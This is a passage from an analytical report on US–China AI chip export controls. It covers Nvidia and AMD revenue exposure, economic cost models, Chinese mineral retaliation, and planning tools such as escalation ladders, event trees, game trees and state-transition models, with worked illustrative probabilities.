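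For now, China's largest sites are small by American standards. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and should reach 141,000 in early 2028. It now has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. An official worried about a single dangerous Chinese model would learn more from the size of the largest Chinese clusters than from the national ratio, which is more useful for questions about research and commercial competition.

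## What do the scenarios cost chipmakers and economies?

A ban on selling a chip to China costs the seller money only if nobody else buys that chip. The same scenario can therefore cost a chipmaker billions of dollars one year and almost nothing another, and both have happened since 2025.

### Nvidia's forecasts and its sales to China

Every three months Nvidia publishes guidance, a forecast of the next quarter's revenue, plus or minus 2 or 3 percent. Since mid-2025 it has, as a precaution, left out data-centre chip sales to China that depend on a licence or on Beijing's consent.

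When the US government required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company had large stocks of it and more parts on order, and could sell only a little of it outside China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for the stock and parts, and told investors that its $45 billion forecast for the next quarter would have been about $8 billion higher without the licence requirement. Over the first nine months of that financial year, it set aside $3.6 billion against unsold inventory, up from $876 million a year earlier, according to a summary of its filing by Game Industry Library (2025). That total covers all its products, but the H20 probably explains most of the increase.

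By August 2025 Washington had promised H20 licences again, but Nvidia still left the chip out of its next forecast, which was $54 billion according to Alpha Spread, a site that republishes earnings calls. Nvidia told investors separately that it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 chips if geopolitical issues eased. Actual sales were about $50 million. VectorShift, a site that summarises earnings calls, reports that Nvidia attributed the lack of large orders to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors.

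A year later, Nvidia sold more in China than it had forecast. In August 2026 it forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter to October, with no data-centre computing revenue from China. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, as CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports.

| Quarter to | Nvidia's assumption about China | Licensed chips sold to China | Revenue forecast | Revenue reported |
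|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | No H20 sales | None | $45 billion | $46.7 billion |
| October 2025 | No H20 sales; $2–5 billion possible on top | About $50 million | $54 billion | $57.0 billion |
| October 2026 | No data-centre computing sales | $2.4 billion | $108 billion | $115.8 billion |
| January 2027 | No data-centre computing sales | Not yet reported | $130 billion | Not yet reported |

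Nvidia's total revenue beat its forecast in all three completed quarters, mostly because of customers outside China. Without the $2.4 billion, revenue in the latest quarter would have been $113.4 billion, still above the top of the forecast range. An investor who had added the midpoint of the August 2025 upside to the forecast would have expected $57.5 billion and seen $57.0 billion, and might have concluded that the Chinese sales had mostly happened. To check a scenario, a planner has to compare both its total and its separate parts with the results.

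Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced on 17 November 2026 that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China, but gave analysts no reason. Nvidia's outlook published that day again excludes China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

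The same article cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress put H200 sales to customers based in China at less than 1 percent of data-centre revenue for the quarter to July, or under $0.9 billion. Adding the $2.4 billion from the next quarter brings the total to at most $3.3 billion. Spread over 600,000 chips, that is at most $5,500 each, far below the price of an H200. Either the Reuters figure is too high, or Nvidia has not counted most of those chips as sales to China. If Nvidia or its distributors still own them, the owner may face another write-off.

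Sales to China are also less profitable than others. Kress told analysts in August that Hopper shipments lowered Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, which was then 75 percent. Washington's cut may be one reason. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, describes it as a 25 percent tariff collected when the chips pass through the United States. CBS News puts it at 15 percent, the share Trump and Huang agreed on for the H20 in 2025. On $2.4 billion of sales, the government would get $600 million at the higher rate and $360 million at the lower.

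### What the chip scenarios are worth in sales

The table converts the scenarios for H200-class chips into dollars at an assumed price of $25,000 a chip. It counts every chip as Nvidia's, although some of the approved and requested chips are AMD's.

For comparison, Nvidia reported revenue of $81.6 billion, $96.2 billion and $115.8 billion for the first three quarters of its current financial year and expects $130 billion for the fourth, a total of about $424 billion. It forecasts 75 percent growth in the following year, which ends in January 2028. That implies revenue of about $741 billion.

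| Scenario for a year | Chips | Sales | Share of $741 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shipments | 0 | $0 | 0 percent |
| The pace of the quarter to October 2026 | 384,000 | $9.6 billion | 1.3 percent |
| Delivery of all the chips approved by May 2026 | 879,000 | $22 billion | 3 percent |
| Delivery of all the chips requested by then | 3.4 million | $85 billion | 11 percent |

In November 2025 Huang put the Chinese market for data-centre computing at about $50 billion a year, which falls between the last two rows. These are gross figures, and sales to China would add almost no revenue while Nvidia's factories are full. The gain is largest when chips are plentiful, but by then Nvidia would probably have to cut its prices elsewhere too.

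### AMD's different choice

AMD, which has a much smaller AI business, also designed a chip for the Chinese market, the MI308. It took a charge of about $800 million in 2025 when Washington required a licence for the chip. After it received licences, AMD sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the last quarter of 2025. It also reversed about $360 million of the charge because it was selling chips it had already written off.

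AMD then included about $100 million of Chinese sales in its forecast for the first quarter of 2026, based on orders it expected to deliver, while Nvidia included none. Both approaches are defensible. AMD had licences and buyers, and a sudden ban would have done little damage because $100 million was about 1 percent of its forecast.

A Chinese order of the same size now matters far more to AMD than to Nvidia. AMD forecasts revenue of about $17 billion for the last quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Surges After Hours As Q3 Sales Surge 45%* (2026). Chinese sales of $1 billion would be 6 percent of that forecast but less than 1 percent of Nvidia's. Estimating the effect of a licence decision from Nvidia's accounts alone will therefore understate the effect on AMD.

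### Where the downside appears

Because Nvidia's forecast contains no Chinese sales, the forecast can't fall when Washington or Beijing blocks them. The loss shows up elsewhere in the accounts, as a write-off on chips already made or a penalty for parts already ordered. A planner can estimate it in advance:

possible write-off = cost of chips in stock + cost of parts on order − what other buyers would pay

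Suppose a company holds $500 million of chips meant for China and has ordered another $300 million of parts. If other buyers would pay $200 million for everything, the possible write-off is $600 million.

The last term of the formula made the H20 so costly for Nvidia, because customers who could buy its better chips had little use for the H20. The January 2026 licensing rule reduces that risk by covering only chips that were already on sale in the United States. Nvidia can offer unsold H200s to other customers, though older chips lose value quickly as newer ones arrive.

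Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and factory capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, mainly because of multiyear contracts for memory chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). About $203 billion falls due in the financial year to January 2028. These commitments depend on other customers' spending on AI and should depend little on direct sales to China, since Nvidia doesn't plan for any.

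Nvidia has also begun to guarantee part of the income of some neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It promises to pay for a portion of a data centre's capacity if necessary, which helps the owner borrow, and takes a share of rental income above the guaranteed amount. If a neocloud lost its Chinese tenants and could not replace them, Nvidia might have to pay. A model that tracks only chip sales would leave out this risk.

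### Does the remote access rule cost $62 billion or nothing?

Estimates of what the November 2026 rule will cost Nvidia vary widely. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could cut data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA. UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri thinks export controls put up to 10 percent of Nvidia's revenue at risk, according to the German article *Nvidia vor den Zahlen*. Kress expects no effect on revenue.

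Nvidia learned of the rule the evening before it published its results. It still raised its growth forecast for the year to January 2028 from 70 to 75 percent, and Kress said on 1 December that the new figure took the rule into account, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *算力有買家、AI 支出未見頂 輝達財務長談資金與供電兩道關卡*. Nvidia had little time to study the complicated rule before raising the forecast, but Kress repeated it two weeks later, after talking to customers. She said cloud companies that had planned to serve China were largely finding other demand, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*.

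The estimates may not contradict each other. Jefferies may be counting the orders that the rule blocks, whereas Kress is describing revenue after other customers have taken the chips. Other customers can take them all only if there is enough unmet demand. In August Kress told analysts that customers' forecasts pointed to "growth doubling", presumably meaning that revenue would double, and that Nvidia couldn't make enough chips for that. Doubling $424 billion gives $847 billion. Nvidia expects to supply about $741 billion, so unmet demand is around $106 billion, which is more than the highest Jefferies estimate.

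Demand for Nvidia's products exceeds what it can make by $106 billion, which is enough to absorb the loss of Chinese renters if other orders don't fall too far. Nvidia expects about a quarter of next year's business, roughly $185 billion, to come from AI developers that it is helping with its own money or credit. Without the remote access rule, those developers could cut their orders by 57 percent before total demand fell below what Nvidia can make. If the rule removes $62 billion of demand, they could cut only 24 percent. The rule may therefore cost Nvidia nothing while the AI boom lasts but a great deal if it ends. These figures are rough because customers in a shortage often order more than they need, so the excess demand may be smaller than $106 billion.

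Neoclouds have less protection. Chip sellers have told them they cannot buy Nvidia processors if Chinese firms rent any of their capacity, according to CNBC's sources, as relayed in Haider's *Neoclouds Told To Choose*. This condition is much stricter than the rule, which requires a licence only above 12 million TPP, and than Nvidia's earlier limit of 50 percent of a customer's chips. A cost estimate based only on the legal text would therefore be too low for neoclouds.

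Research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with the Jefferies estimate, because cloud contracts often run for several years and a delayed contract may still go ahead. Investors also appear to be avoiding such projects. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that capital markets are "putting the brakes on anything related to China". Kress said that neoclouds generally face higher borrowing costs and are reconsidering how much they can afford to build.

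### From lost sales to lost jobs

Industry groups and think tanks often include losses in research and employment in their estimates. One example is *Decoupling Risks*, published in November 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that wants export controls kept to a minimum. Its model covers all semiconductors, from memory to the simple chips in cars, and its scenarios range up to a complete end to American chip sales in China. ITIF acknowledges that current controls are much narrower.

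The model has three steps, and all of them start from 2024 figures.

1. **Lost sales.** China bought $151.3 billion of chips, and American firms supplied 50.7 percent of them, or $76.7 billion. A full cut-off removes all of this, and the milder scenarios remove 50, 25 or 10 percent.
2. **Research spending.** American chip firms spent 17.7 percent of revenue on research and development. ITIF multiplies the lost sales by that share, which gives $13.6 billion for the full cut-off, about a quarter of the industry's research budget.
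3. **Jobs.** The industry had $318 billion of revenue and 345,000 workers, or about $920,000 per worker. Dividing the lost sales by that figure gives 83,000 jobs. ITIF then assumes that each one supports 5.7 others in the wider economy, such as hauliers and restaurant staff.

| Scenario, first year | Lost sales | Lost research spending | Lost industry jobs | Other jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
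| Full cut-off | $76.7 billion | $13.6 billion | 83,000 | 474,000 |
| 50 percent | $38.4 billion | $6.8 billion | 42,000 | 237,000 |
| 25 percent | $19.2 billion | $3.4 billion | 21,000 | 119,000 |
| Entity List only, 10 percent | $7.7 billion | $1.4 billion | 8,300 | 47,000 |

ITIF expects that ten years after a full cut-off, American firms would be losing $91.1 billion in sales and $16.6 billion in research spending a year. They would have 39.5 percent of the world market instead of 48 percent.

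The last row of the table is the nearest match for the return of the Affiliates Rule, but ITIF assumed the 10 percent figure and did not estimate it from the sales of listed firms. Each number in the table is proportional to the lost sales, so the scenarios differ only in the assumed percentage. If the rule affected 3 percent of Chinese purchases, for example, multiplying the top row by 0.03 would give $2.3 billion of lost sales and 2,500 lost industry jobs.

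The model leaves no room for other buyers. Adding them takes one more term:

net loss = lost sales × (1 − share resold elsewhere)

ITIF in effect assumes that chipmakers would resell none of the chips barred from China to other buyers, while Kress's account implies that they would resell nearly all of them. If they resold 80 percent, the full cut-off would reduce sales by $15 billion and industry employment by 17,000 jobs.

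Nvidia's accounts are a partial test of the second step. In the quarter to October 2026, China supplied 2 percent of its revenue, and total revenue had doubled from a year earlier. Nvidia reports that its operating expenses, which include research, rose from $5.8 billion to $9.2 billion over that year. Export controls didn't visibly leave it short of research money. The link between sales and research is also weaker at Nvidia, because all its operating expenses together came to only 8 percent of revenue, less than half the share that ITIF uses for research alone. Nvidia might have spent more with open access to China, so this doesn't show that controls do no harm.

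The test also provides little information about other chipmakers. ITIF's $76.7 billion includes $20.1 billion of memory chips, which are currently scarce and should be easy to sell elsewhere, and $9.7 billion of analogue chips, which handle signals such as sound and power. A shortage of AI processors doesn't help analogue chipmakers, so the ITIF calculation may be more accurate for them. They are also more exposed than Nvidia if a broken truce leads Chinese customers to avoid American parts in general.

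ITIF's method of estimating competitors' gains fits AI chips badly. It divides the lost American sales among other countries by their 2022 market shares, which gives South Korea $20.6 billion and China only $9.1 billion. This assumes that Washington doesn't use its jurisdiction over foreign-made chips that rely on American technology. Washington does use it for AI chips, so Huawei would be the main winner from a ban, to the extent it can make enough chips. Beijing also prefers domestic suppliers, so after a complete break Chinese firms would probably gain more than the 12 percent of lost sales that ITIF assigns them.

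ITIF's baseline also includes a large fall in American firms' share of the Chinese market, even with no new controls. The market shares ITIF publishes for the partial scenarios imply that, without a cut-off, the American share would fall from 50.7 percent to about 31 percent after five years, because Chinese demand grows much faster in the model than American sales there. Most of the fall to 23.6 percent in the 25 percent scenario therefore comes from the baseline.

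Its best argument is that, in the longer term, foreign rivals would invest the revenue that American firms lose, improve their products and then compete in other countries too. Nvidia expects shortages to last until at least January 2028, so losing Chinese sales costs it little for now. Losing Chinese customers would cost it more in 2030 if by then they have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips and Nvidia has processors to spare.

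### What Chinese retaliation would cost

The cost of a mineral ban depends far more on the value of what factories make with the mineral than on the mineral's price. Suppose a maker of radio chips spends $2 million a year on gallium and sells $400 million of chips. If the price of gallium doubles, the company pays another $2 million a year. If it runs out of gallium for a month, it loses about $33 million of sales.

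China's share of production roughly indicates which bans would hurt. The US Geological Survey estimates that in 2025 China produced 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times. An American buyer cut off from Chinese antimony can try to outbid others for the remaining 64 percent, but a gallium buyer would have almost no suppliers other than recyclers, traders with stocks and intermediaries who resell Chinese metal.

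In November 2024, the USGS estimated that a total Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would reduce US output by $3.4 billion, which is about 0.01 percent of the US economy and less than the charge Nvidia took on its H20 chips. China banned exports of both metals to the United States the next month. Total output is a poor measure of some of the damage, because a missing radar or missile part matters more than its price suggests.

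The rare-earth controls that would return on 10 January are more dangerous than the minerals ban. American companies could get round the ban by buying through other countries, but this would be riskier under the rare-earth controls, which also cover goods made outside China. The controls also placed rare earths for making advanced chips under case-by-case review, so Beijing could delay supplies to chip factories and equipment makers in Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands without announcing a ban.

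Nvidia's shortage makes this kind of retaliation worse. When demand exceeds supply, a lost customer costs the company little, but every chip it can't make is a lost sale. At sales of $741 billion a year, a supplier stoppage of less than five days would cost Nvidia $9.6 billion, which is what a year of H200 sales would bring in at the pace of the quarter to October 2026. Some of those sales would be delayed rather than lost. Even so, a supply cutoff is probably a bigger risk to a chipmaker than losing the Chinese market.

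Available models of whole economies handle tariffs better than bans. An economist can enter a 20 percent tariff directly as a higher price. For a ban, the economist has to guess which factories would stop, for how long, and what they could use instead, and the result depends mostly on those guesses. Models of complete technological separation give much larger losses. A 2021 working paper published by the International Monetary Fund estimated the long-run loss at around 5 percent of output for many economies, because countries would trade less, use workers and capital less well, and learn less from one another's technology. This estimate can't simply be scaled down for a three-month lapse in a truce, since know-how spreads over years.

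Data-centre investment is a more useful starting point for 2027. Nvidia expects the five largest cloud companies to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. If Chinese controls delayed 5 percent of the 2027 total, $65 billion of spending would slip into a later year. That is close to the $76.7 billion that ITIF calculates for losing the entire Chinese chip market, though the disruption would be much smaller.

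## How are paths of escalation and de-escalation represented?

A rare-earth cutoff in January would follow a series of decisions in which Washington and Beijing react to each other. Planners have four common ways to represent such a series. An escalation ladder ranks possible moves by severity, and an event tree gives each sequence of events a probability. A game tree shows what each government would choose if it tried to anticipate the other's reply. A state-transition model tracks the general condition of the relationship, such as truce or open conflict, from one period to the next, leaving out individual moves.

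### The escalation ladder

The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn argued in *On Escalation* (1965) that a conflict intensifies in steps, with choices to make at each one. According to the magazine Prospect, he was answering the idea that escalation would be an unstoppable rush to disaster. His ladder had 44 rungs in seven groups, from diplomatic gestures to all-out nuclear war. He called it a "scenario generator", according to extracts in *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, a page on the hobby site Baloogan Campaign wiki. He also compared it to a lift in a seven-floor department store, with several options of similar severity on each floor.

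Most of the rungs concern war, but the department store works well for trade. An illustrative version for chip controls might have five floors.

| Floor | Example | How a government steps back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Protest or threat | China threatens countermeasures to the remote access rule | It leaves the threat unused |
| 2. Unpublished pressure | Officials slow licences or discourage purchases | Officials change their practice, which outsiders can't easily confirm |
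| 3. Narrow new control | China requires licences for some robots | It withdraws the rule or licenses generously |
| 4. Broad control that reaches companies in other countries | The Affiliates Rule; China's October 2025 rare-earth controls | It suspends the rule |
| 5. Refusal of nearly all licences | China's squeeze on rare-earth magnets in spring 2025 | It approves licences and clears the backlog |

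The remote access rule is hard to place. Its text applies worldwide, which puts it on the fourth floor, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews data-centre applications case by case. If it approves most of them, the rule will be on the third floor in practice. The two governments may also place the same measure differently. American officials could see the Affiliates Rule as closing a loophole, while China's reply suggests that Beijing saw it as a major escalation.

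A move's place on the escalation ladder also depends on how long it lasts. Kahn put a "peaceful" worldwide embargo on rung 20, above an accidental use of a nuclear weapon on rung 15, partly because an embargo continues. By the same logic, a rare-earth control that lasts six months belongs on a higher rung than one that lasts three weeks.

His idea of compound escalation is probably the most useful for chips. A government can raise the overall pressure while keeping each act modest by retaliating in a different arena. China could do this in many arenas. On 9 November it extended its suspension of a 24 percent tariff, port fees on US-linked ships, measures against 27 American companies and sanctions on five US-linked units of the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). Beijing could let several of these measures return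 together, each a modest step on its own.

The ladder contains no dates or probabilities, and it can suggest that a government controls how far it escalates. The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder* argues that opponents' choices and chance can make escalation unexpectedly slippery or rigid. The chip dispute has examples of both. China answered the Affiliates Rule with worldwide controls in nine days, but had not retaliated directly against the remote access rule after two weeks. Kahn devoted one chapter of his book to the ladder metaphor's defects and another to de-escalation.

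### An event tree for 10 January 2027

In an event tree, each branch has a probability that depends on the branches before it. To find the probability of a whole path, the planner multiplies the probabilities along it. The figures in this example illustrate the method and are not a forecast.

The first event is the meeting between Trump and Xi at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that they publicly commit to a truce beyond 10 January. If they do, the chance of an extension is 70 percent, of a wider deal 25 percent and of a lapse 5 percent. If they don't, the chances are 50, 5 and 45 percent.

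Averaging over the two kinds of meeting gives a 60 percent chance of an extension, 15 percent of a wider deal and 25 percent of a lapse. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent left open the possibility of either an extension or a wider deal, according to ChinaTechNews. A lapse here means that BIS's stay ends and the Affiliates Rule returns, whatever Beijing does.

The last events come in the two months after 10 January. If the truce is extended, there is a 30 percent chance that Washington introduces significant new chip controls anyway. If it lapses, there is an 80 percent chance that China's October 2025 rare-earth controls return. The second figure is high because China's suspension of those controls ends on the same day, so Beijing would have to act to keep them off.

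| What happens | After a commitment in Miami | After no commitment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider deal | 12.5% | 2.5% | 15% |
| Extension, no new US chip controls | 24.5% | 17.5% | 42% |
| Extension, new US chip controls | 10.5% | 7.5% | 18% |
| Lapse, rare-earth controls return | 2% | 18% | 20% |
| Lapse, China keeps its suspension | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A lapse followed by retaliation has a 20 percent chance, and new American controls during an extended truce have an 18 percent chance. A company that prepares only for the January deadline would therefore miss a scenario about as likely as the one it prepared for. If the chance of new controls after an extension were 35 percent instead of 30, that path would be the more likely of the two, at 21 percent.

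The two paths would split at the Miami meeting, depending on whether it produces a commitment. With a commitment, the chance of a lapse with retaliation falls to 4 percent, while the chance of tightening inside the truce rises to 21 percent. Without one, the chances are 36 and 15 percent. A chipmaker could wait until 16 December to decide which path to spend more on preparing for, provided its precautions take less than three and a half weeks.

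This tree leaves out plausible events. Washington might issue new controls after a lapse, or even after a wider deal. China can also tighten its restrictions during the truce. Its robot licences start on 29 December, and Reuters reports that restrictions on some AI and biotechnology products will follow, according to the German article *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026). A planner can add branches for these events, but each one at least doubles the number of paths it applies to, and few people could defend all the probabilities in a tree with more than five or six events.

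### Expiry dates that move together

Several suspensions end on 10 January, including the stay on the Affiliates Rule and China's suspensions of the 24 percent tariff and the port fees. A spreadsheet that lists each in a separate row with its own probability of lapsing, say 25 percent, can be very misleading.

| | If independent | If completely tied |
|---|---|---|
| All three lapse | 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1.6 percent | 25 percent |
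| At least one lapses | 1 − 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 58 percent | 25 percent |

If one political decision governs all three lapses, a planner who treats them as independent will wrongly expect some disruption more often than not, and almost never all of it at once. Suppose an importer would lose $10 million from each lapse and can survive a loss of $25 million, so it fails only if all three happen. Assuming independence, the chance of failure is 1.6 percent, which the importer might reasonably ignore, but the real chance could be 25 percent.

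The evidence favours a strong tie between the US and Chinese suspensions. In November Beijing extended its tariff suspension, mineral waivers and port-fee suspension on a single day, and attributed the tariff decision to the leaders' meeting in Washington. BIS also extended the Affiliates stay to match the truce. One suspension could still end without the others, since either government might keep one going as a gesture. The event tree allows for that by giving rare-earth controls an 80 percent chance of returning after a lapse. If they instead had a 25 percent chance of returning, independent of the lapse, the chance of a lapse with retaliation would be 6 percent instead of 20.

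China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports needs separate treatment because its suspension runs until 27 January (Voice of America, 2026). By then Beijing will have seen what Washington did on the 10th. A planner should therefore assign a much higher probability to the ban's return if the truce has lapsed than if it has not.

### Signposts

A signpost is an event the planner names in advance as a reason to change the probabilities. A missing announcement can be a signpost, but only if the planner knows when the announcement normally comes.

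The Bureau of Industry and Security filed its extension in November, four days before the stay was due to end. The docket number, 261027-0002, appears to contain the date 27 October, so officials may have been working on the extension for more than a week before outsiders could see it. China extended its main suspensions only one day before they expired. In August 2025, Trump also extended the tariff truce one day before its deadline, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2025).

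Suppose the signpost is that BIS has published no extension by the end of Wednesday 6 January, four days before the stay runs out. This silence is certain if the stay is going to lapse. If it isn't, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that BIS is merely late. Out of 100 such Januaries, 25 end in a lapse and BIS is silent in all of them. In the other 75 it is silent in 15. So BIS is silent in 40 cases, and 25 of those end in a lapse:

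chance of a lapse after silence = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20) = 0.625

The chance of a lapse rises from 25 to 62.5 percent. The 20 percent chance that BIS would be late with an extension is a guess, because BIS has extended this stay only once. If BIS were late 80 percent of the time, the same silence would raise the chance of a lapse only to 29 percent. Silence from Beijing four days before the deadline should count for about this little, because China was also silent at that point in November, when it fully intended to continue the truce.

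A later signpost gives stronger evidence but leaves less time to act on it. If BIS would still be silent at the close of Friday 8 January in 5 percent of cases where an extension followed, silence at that point would put the chance of a lapse at 87 percent. The exporter would then have one weekend to stop its shipments.

Planners also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. One stalled negotiation could delay announcements from both BIS and China's commerce ministry, so if both are silent, the second silence may add almost no information. Treating the two silences as independent signs, each as informative as in the first calculation, would raise the estimated chance of a lapse to 89 percent.

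### The game tree

An event tree has fixed probabilities, whatever the governments think of each other. In a game tree, each government chooses the branch it prefers after working out what the other would do next. The planner works backwards from the last decision.

Suppose Washington is deciding whether to add chip controls during the truce, and Beijing will then decide whether to retaliate. The values below are invented, and higher is better.

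| Washington's choice | Beijing's reply | Value to Washington | Value to Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the rules alone | None needed | 3 | 3 |
| Adds controls | Absorbs them | 4 | 1 |
| Adds controls | Retaliates | 0 | 0 |

Once Washington has added controls, Beijing gets a payoff of 1 if it absorbs them and 0 if it retaliates, so it absorbs them. Washington can predict this, so it adds the controls and gets 4 instead of 3. A Chinese threat to retaliate does not deter Washington, because carrying it out would leave China worse off than absorbing the controls.

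Now suppose that Xi would look weak before the 2027 leadership congress if he did nothing, so absorbing the controls is worth −1 to Beijing. Beijing would then retaliate, and Washington would do better to leave the rules alone. American officials don't know which case they are in. If they think the chance of retaliation is q, adding controls is worth 4 × (1 − q) on average, which is more than the 3 they get from leaving the rules alone only when q is below 25 percent. Beijing can therefore deter new controls by persuading Washington that the chance of retaliation is above 25 percent.

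The remote access rule fits this game if Bessent and his allies thought retaliation unlikely. It also fits a domestic explanation, in which an election defeat and the Nvidia scandal made inaction worth less than 3 to the White House. A planner can't tell from the outcome alone whether the perceived probability of retaliation or the value of inaction was different.

The game also simplifies the American choice, since Washington can publish a rule and then enforce it loosely. The Straits Times reports an Institute for Progress estimate that overseas rentals would have provided nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. Strict enforcement would threaten much of that supply, and Zhou Mi, the commerce ministry researcher, said China's response would depend on the effect on its companies. A more realistic game tree would put Beijing's main decision after BIS starts granting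 or refusing licences.

A game tree also treats each government as a single player with known preferences, but in November the US Treasury and Commerce Department wanted different things, and Trump publicly endorsed neither position. Still, working through a game tree exposes a weakness in the event tree. The 30 percent chance of new controls after an extension would fall if Washington came to expect retaliation, so the planner can't raise one probability and assume the others will stay the same.

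### Why a threat or an offer is believed

Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), studied threats that would hurt whoever carries them out. Such a threat works only if the other side believes it will suffer if it refuses. It must also believe it will be spared if it complies, because otherwise it has no reason to give in.

Washington has threatened a tariff of up to 40 percent on Chinese goods but hasn't spelled out what would trigger it, according to Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat*. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) has proposed a 20 percent rate, which includes an existing 12.5 percent tariff over forced labour, so many goods would pay an extra 7.5 points. Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs*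 (2026) explains that if USTR decided that talks had failed to address its concerns, the combined rate would instead be up to 40 percent, or an extra 27.5 points, on all Chinese goods. Business Standard also reports that one unnamed official said the higher rate could apply if Beijing broke last year's trade deal.

The timetable makes the threat less immediate. Public comments close on 5 January, and the hearing starts on 25 January, 15 days after the truce expires. Unless USTR shortens its procedure, it can't impose the 40 percent rate on the day the truce lapses. Beijing also has reason to doubt that compliance would protect it, since BIS issued the remote access rule while Chinese suspensions were in force.

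In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon argued that a government can convincingly show it means what it says only by doing something a bluffing government would be unwilling to do. It can spend resources at once, which he called sinking costs, or it can tie its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to abandon later.

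Leaders can easily praise each other at a summit whether or not a truce will last, so their praise is weak evidence that it will. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that Trump and Xi praise each other in Miami if the truce is going to survive, and an 80 percent chance if it is going to lapse. The praise then lowers the chance of a lapse only from 25 to 22 percent. The Miami commitment in the event tree changes that chance far more because it names a specific result, and each leader would have to explain why it didn't happen if it failed.

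The purchase of 50 Boeing jets is a weaker signal than its price suggests, because a Chinese airline needs aircraft whether or not the truce lasts. The extension of the minerals suspension was more convincing, because a government preparing for confrontation would have been less willing to give up a way to retaliate silently. Public threats can also commit a leader to act, if voters punish retreat. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff in October 2025 and dropped it within weeks with few visible consequences for himself, which gives Beijing reason to discount his next threat.

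An offer also needs domestic support. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international bargaining as a game at two tables. Negotiators face each other at one table, while at the other each faces the legislators, ministries, companies and voters whose support the deal needs. He called the set of deals that would win enough domestic support a win-set. An agreement is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap.

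Extending the Affiliates stay needs little domestic support, since BIS can do it by issuing a short notice. Allowing Blackwell sales in two or three years, as Trump has suggested, needs much more. His term ends in January 2029, so a future president might have to keep the promise, and Congress could forbid the sales before then. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump had less room to deliver on his promises since the midterms. Chinese negotiators should therefore value a renewed stay more highly than a distant offer of better chips.

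A small win-set can also help a negotiator. Trump could tell Xi that Congress will pass the MATCH Act, the bill to restrict chipmaking equipment, unless China supplies more rare earths. This works only if Beijing believes both that the bill is likely to pass and that Trump could stop it. Putnam distinguished a government that chooses to break a deal from one that can't get it through at home. In the second case, even a leader's sincere assurances give a planner little help in forecasting.

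### The state-transition model

RANE predicted in August 2025 that the White House would hold back new export controls while the truce lasted and add more if talks collapsed. This two-state model of truce and conflict failed about seven weeks later, when BIS issued the Affiliates Rule during the truce. A more useful model needs at least four states.

- **Truce:** the suspensions continue and neither side adds a significant control.
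- **Partial tightening:** one side adds a control or lets a suspension lapse, and the other holds back.
- **Open conflict:** both sides impose or restore major controls.
- **Settlement:** a lasting agreement replaces the temporary suspensions.

The event tree gives the chances for the two months after 10 January: truce 42 percent, partial tightening 23 percent, open conflict 20 percent and settlement 15 percent. Partial tightening covers both new American controls during an extended truce and a truce that lapses without a Chinese response. For the following two months, the planner needs the chance of moving from each state to every other. These chances are also illustrative.

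| From | To truce | To partial tightening | To open conflict | To settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truce | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Partial tightening | 30% | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| Open conflict | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| Settlement | 10% | 10% | 0% | 80% |

The planner finds the chance of open conflict in the second period by multiplying the chance of each starting state by its entry in the open-conflict column and adding the results: 0.42 × 0.10 + 0.23 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.18. The same calculation gives 42 percent for truce, 25 percent for partial tightening and 15 percent for settlement.

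The totals seem almost unchanged between the two periods, but they hide a lot of movement. There is a 30 percent chance that open conflict occurs in at least one period, but only an 18 percent chance that it is under way at the end. A factory that would run out of gallium in a month should base its plans on the 30 percent figure.

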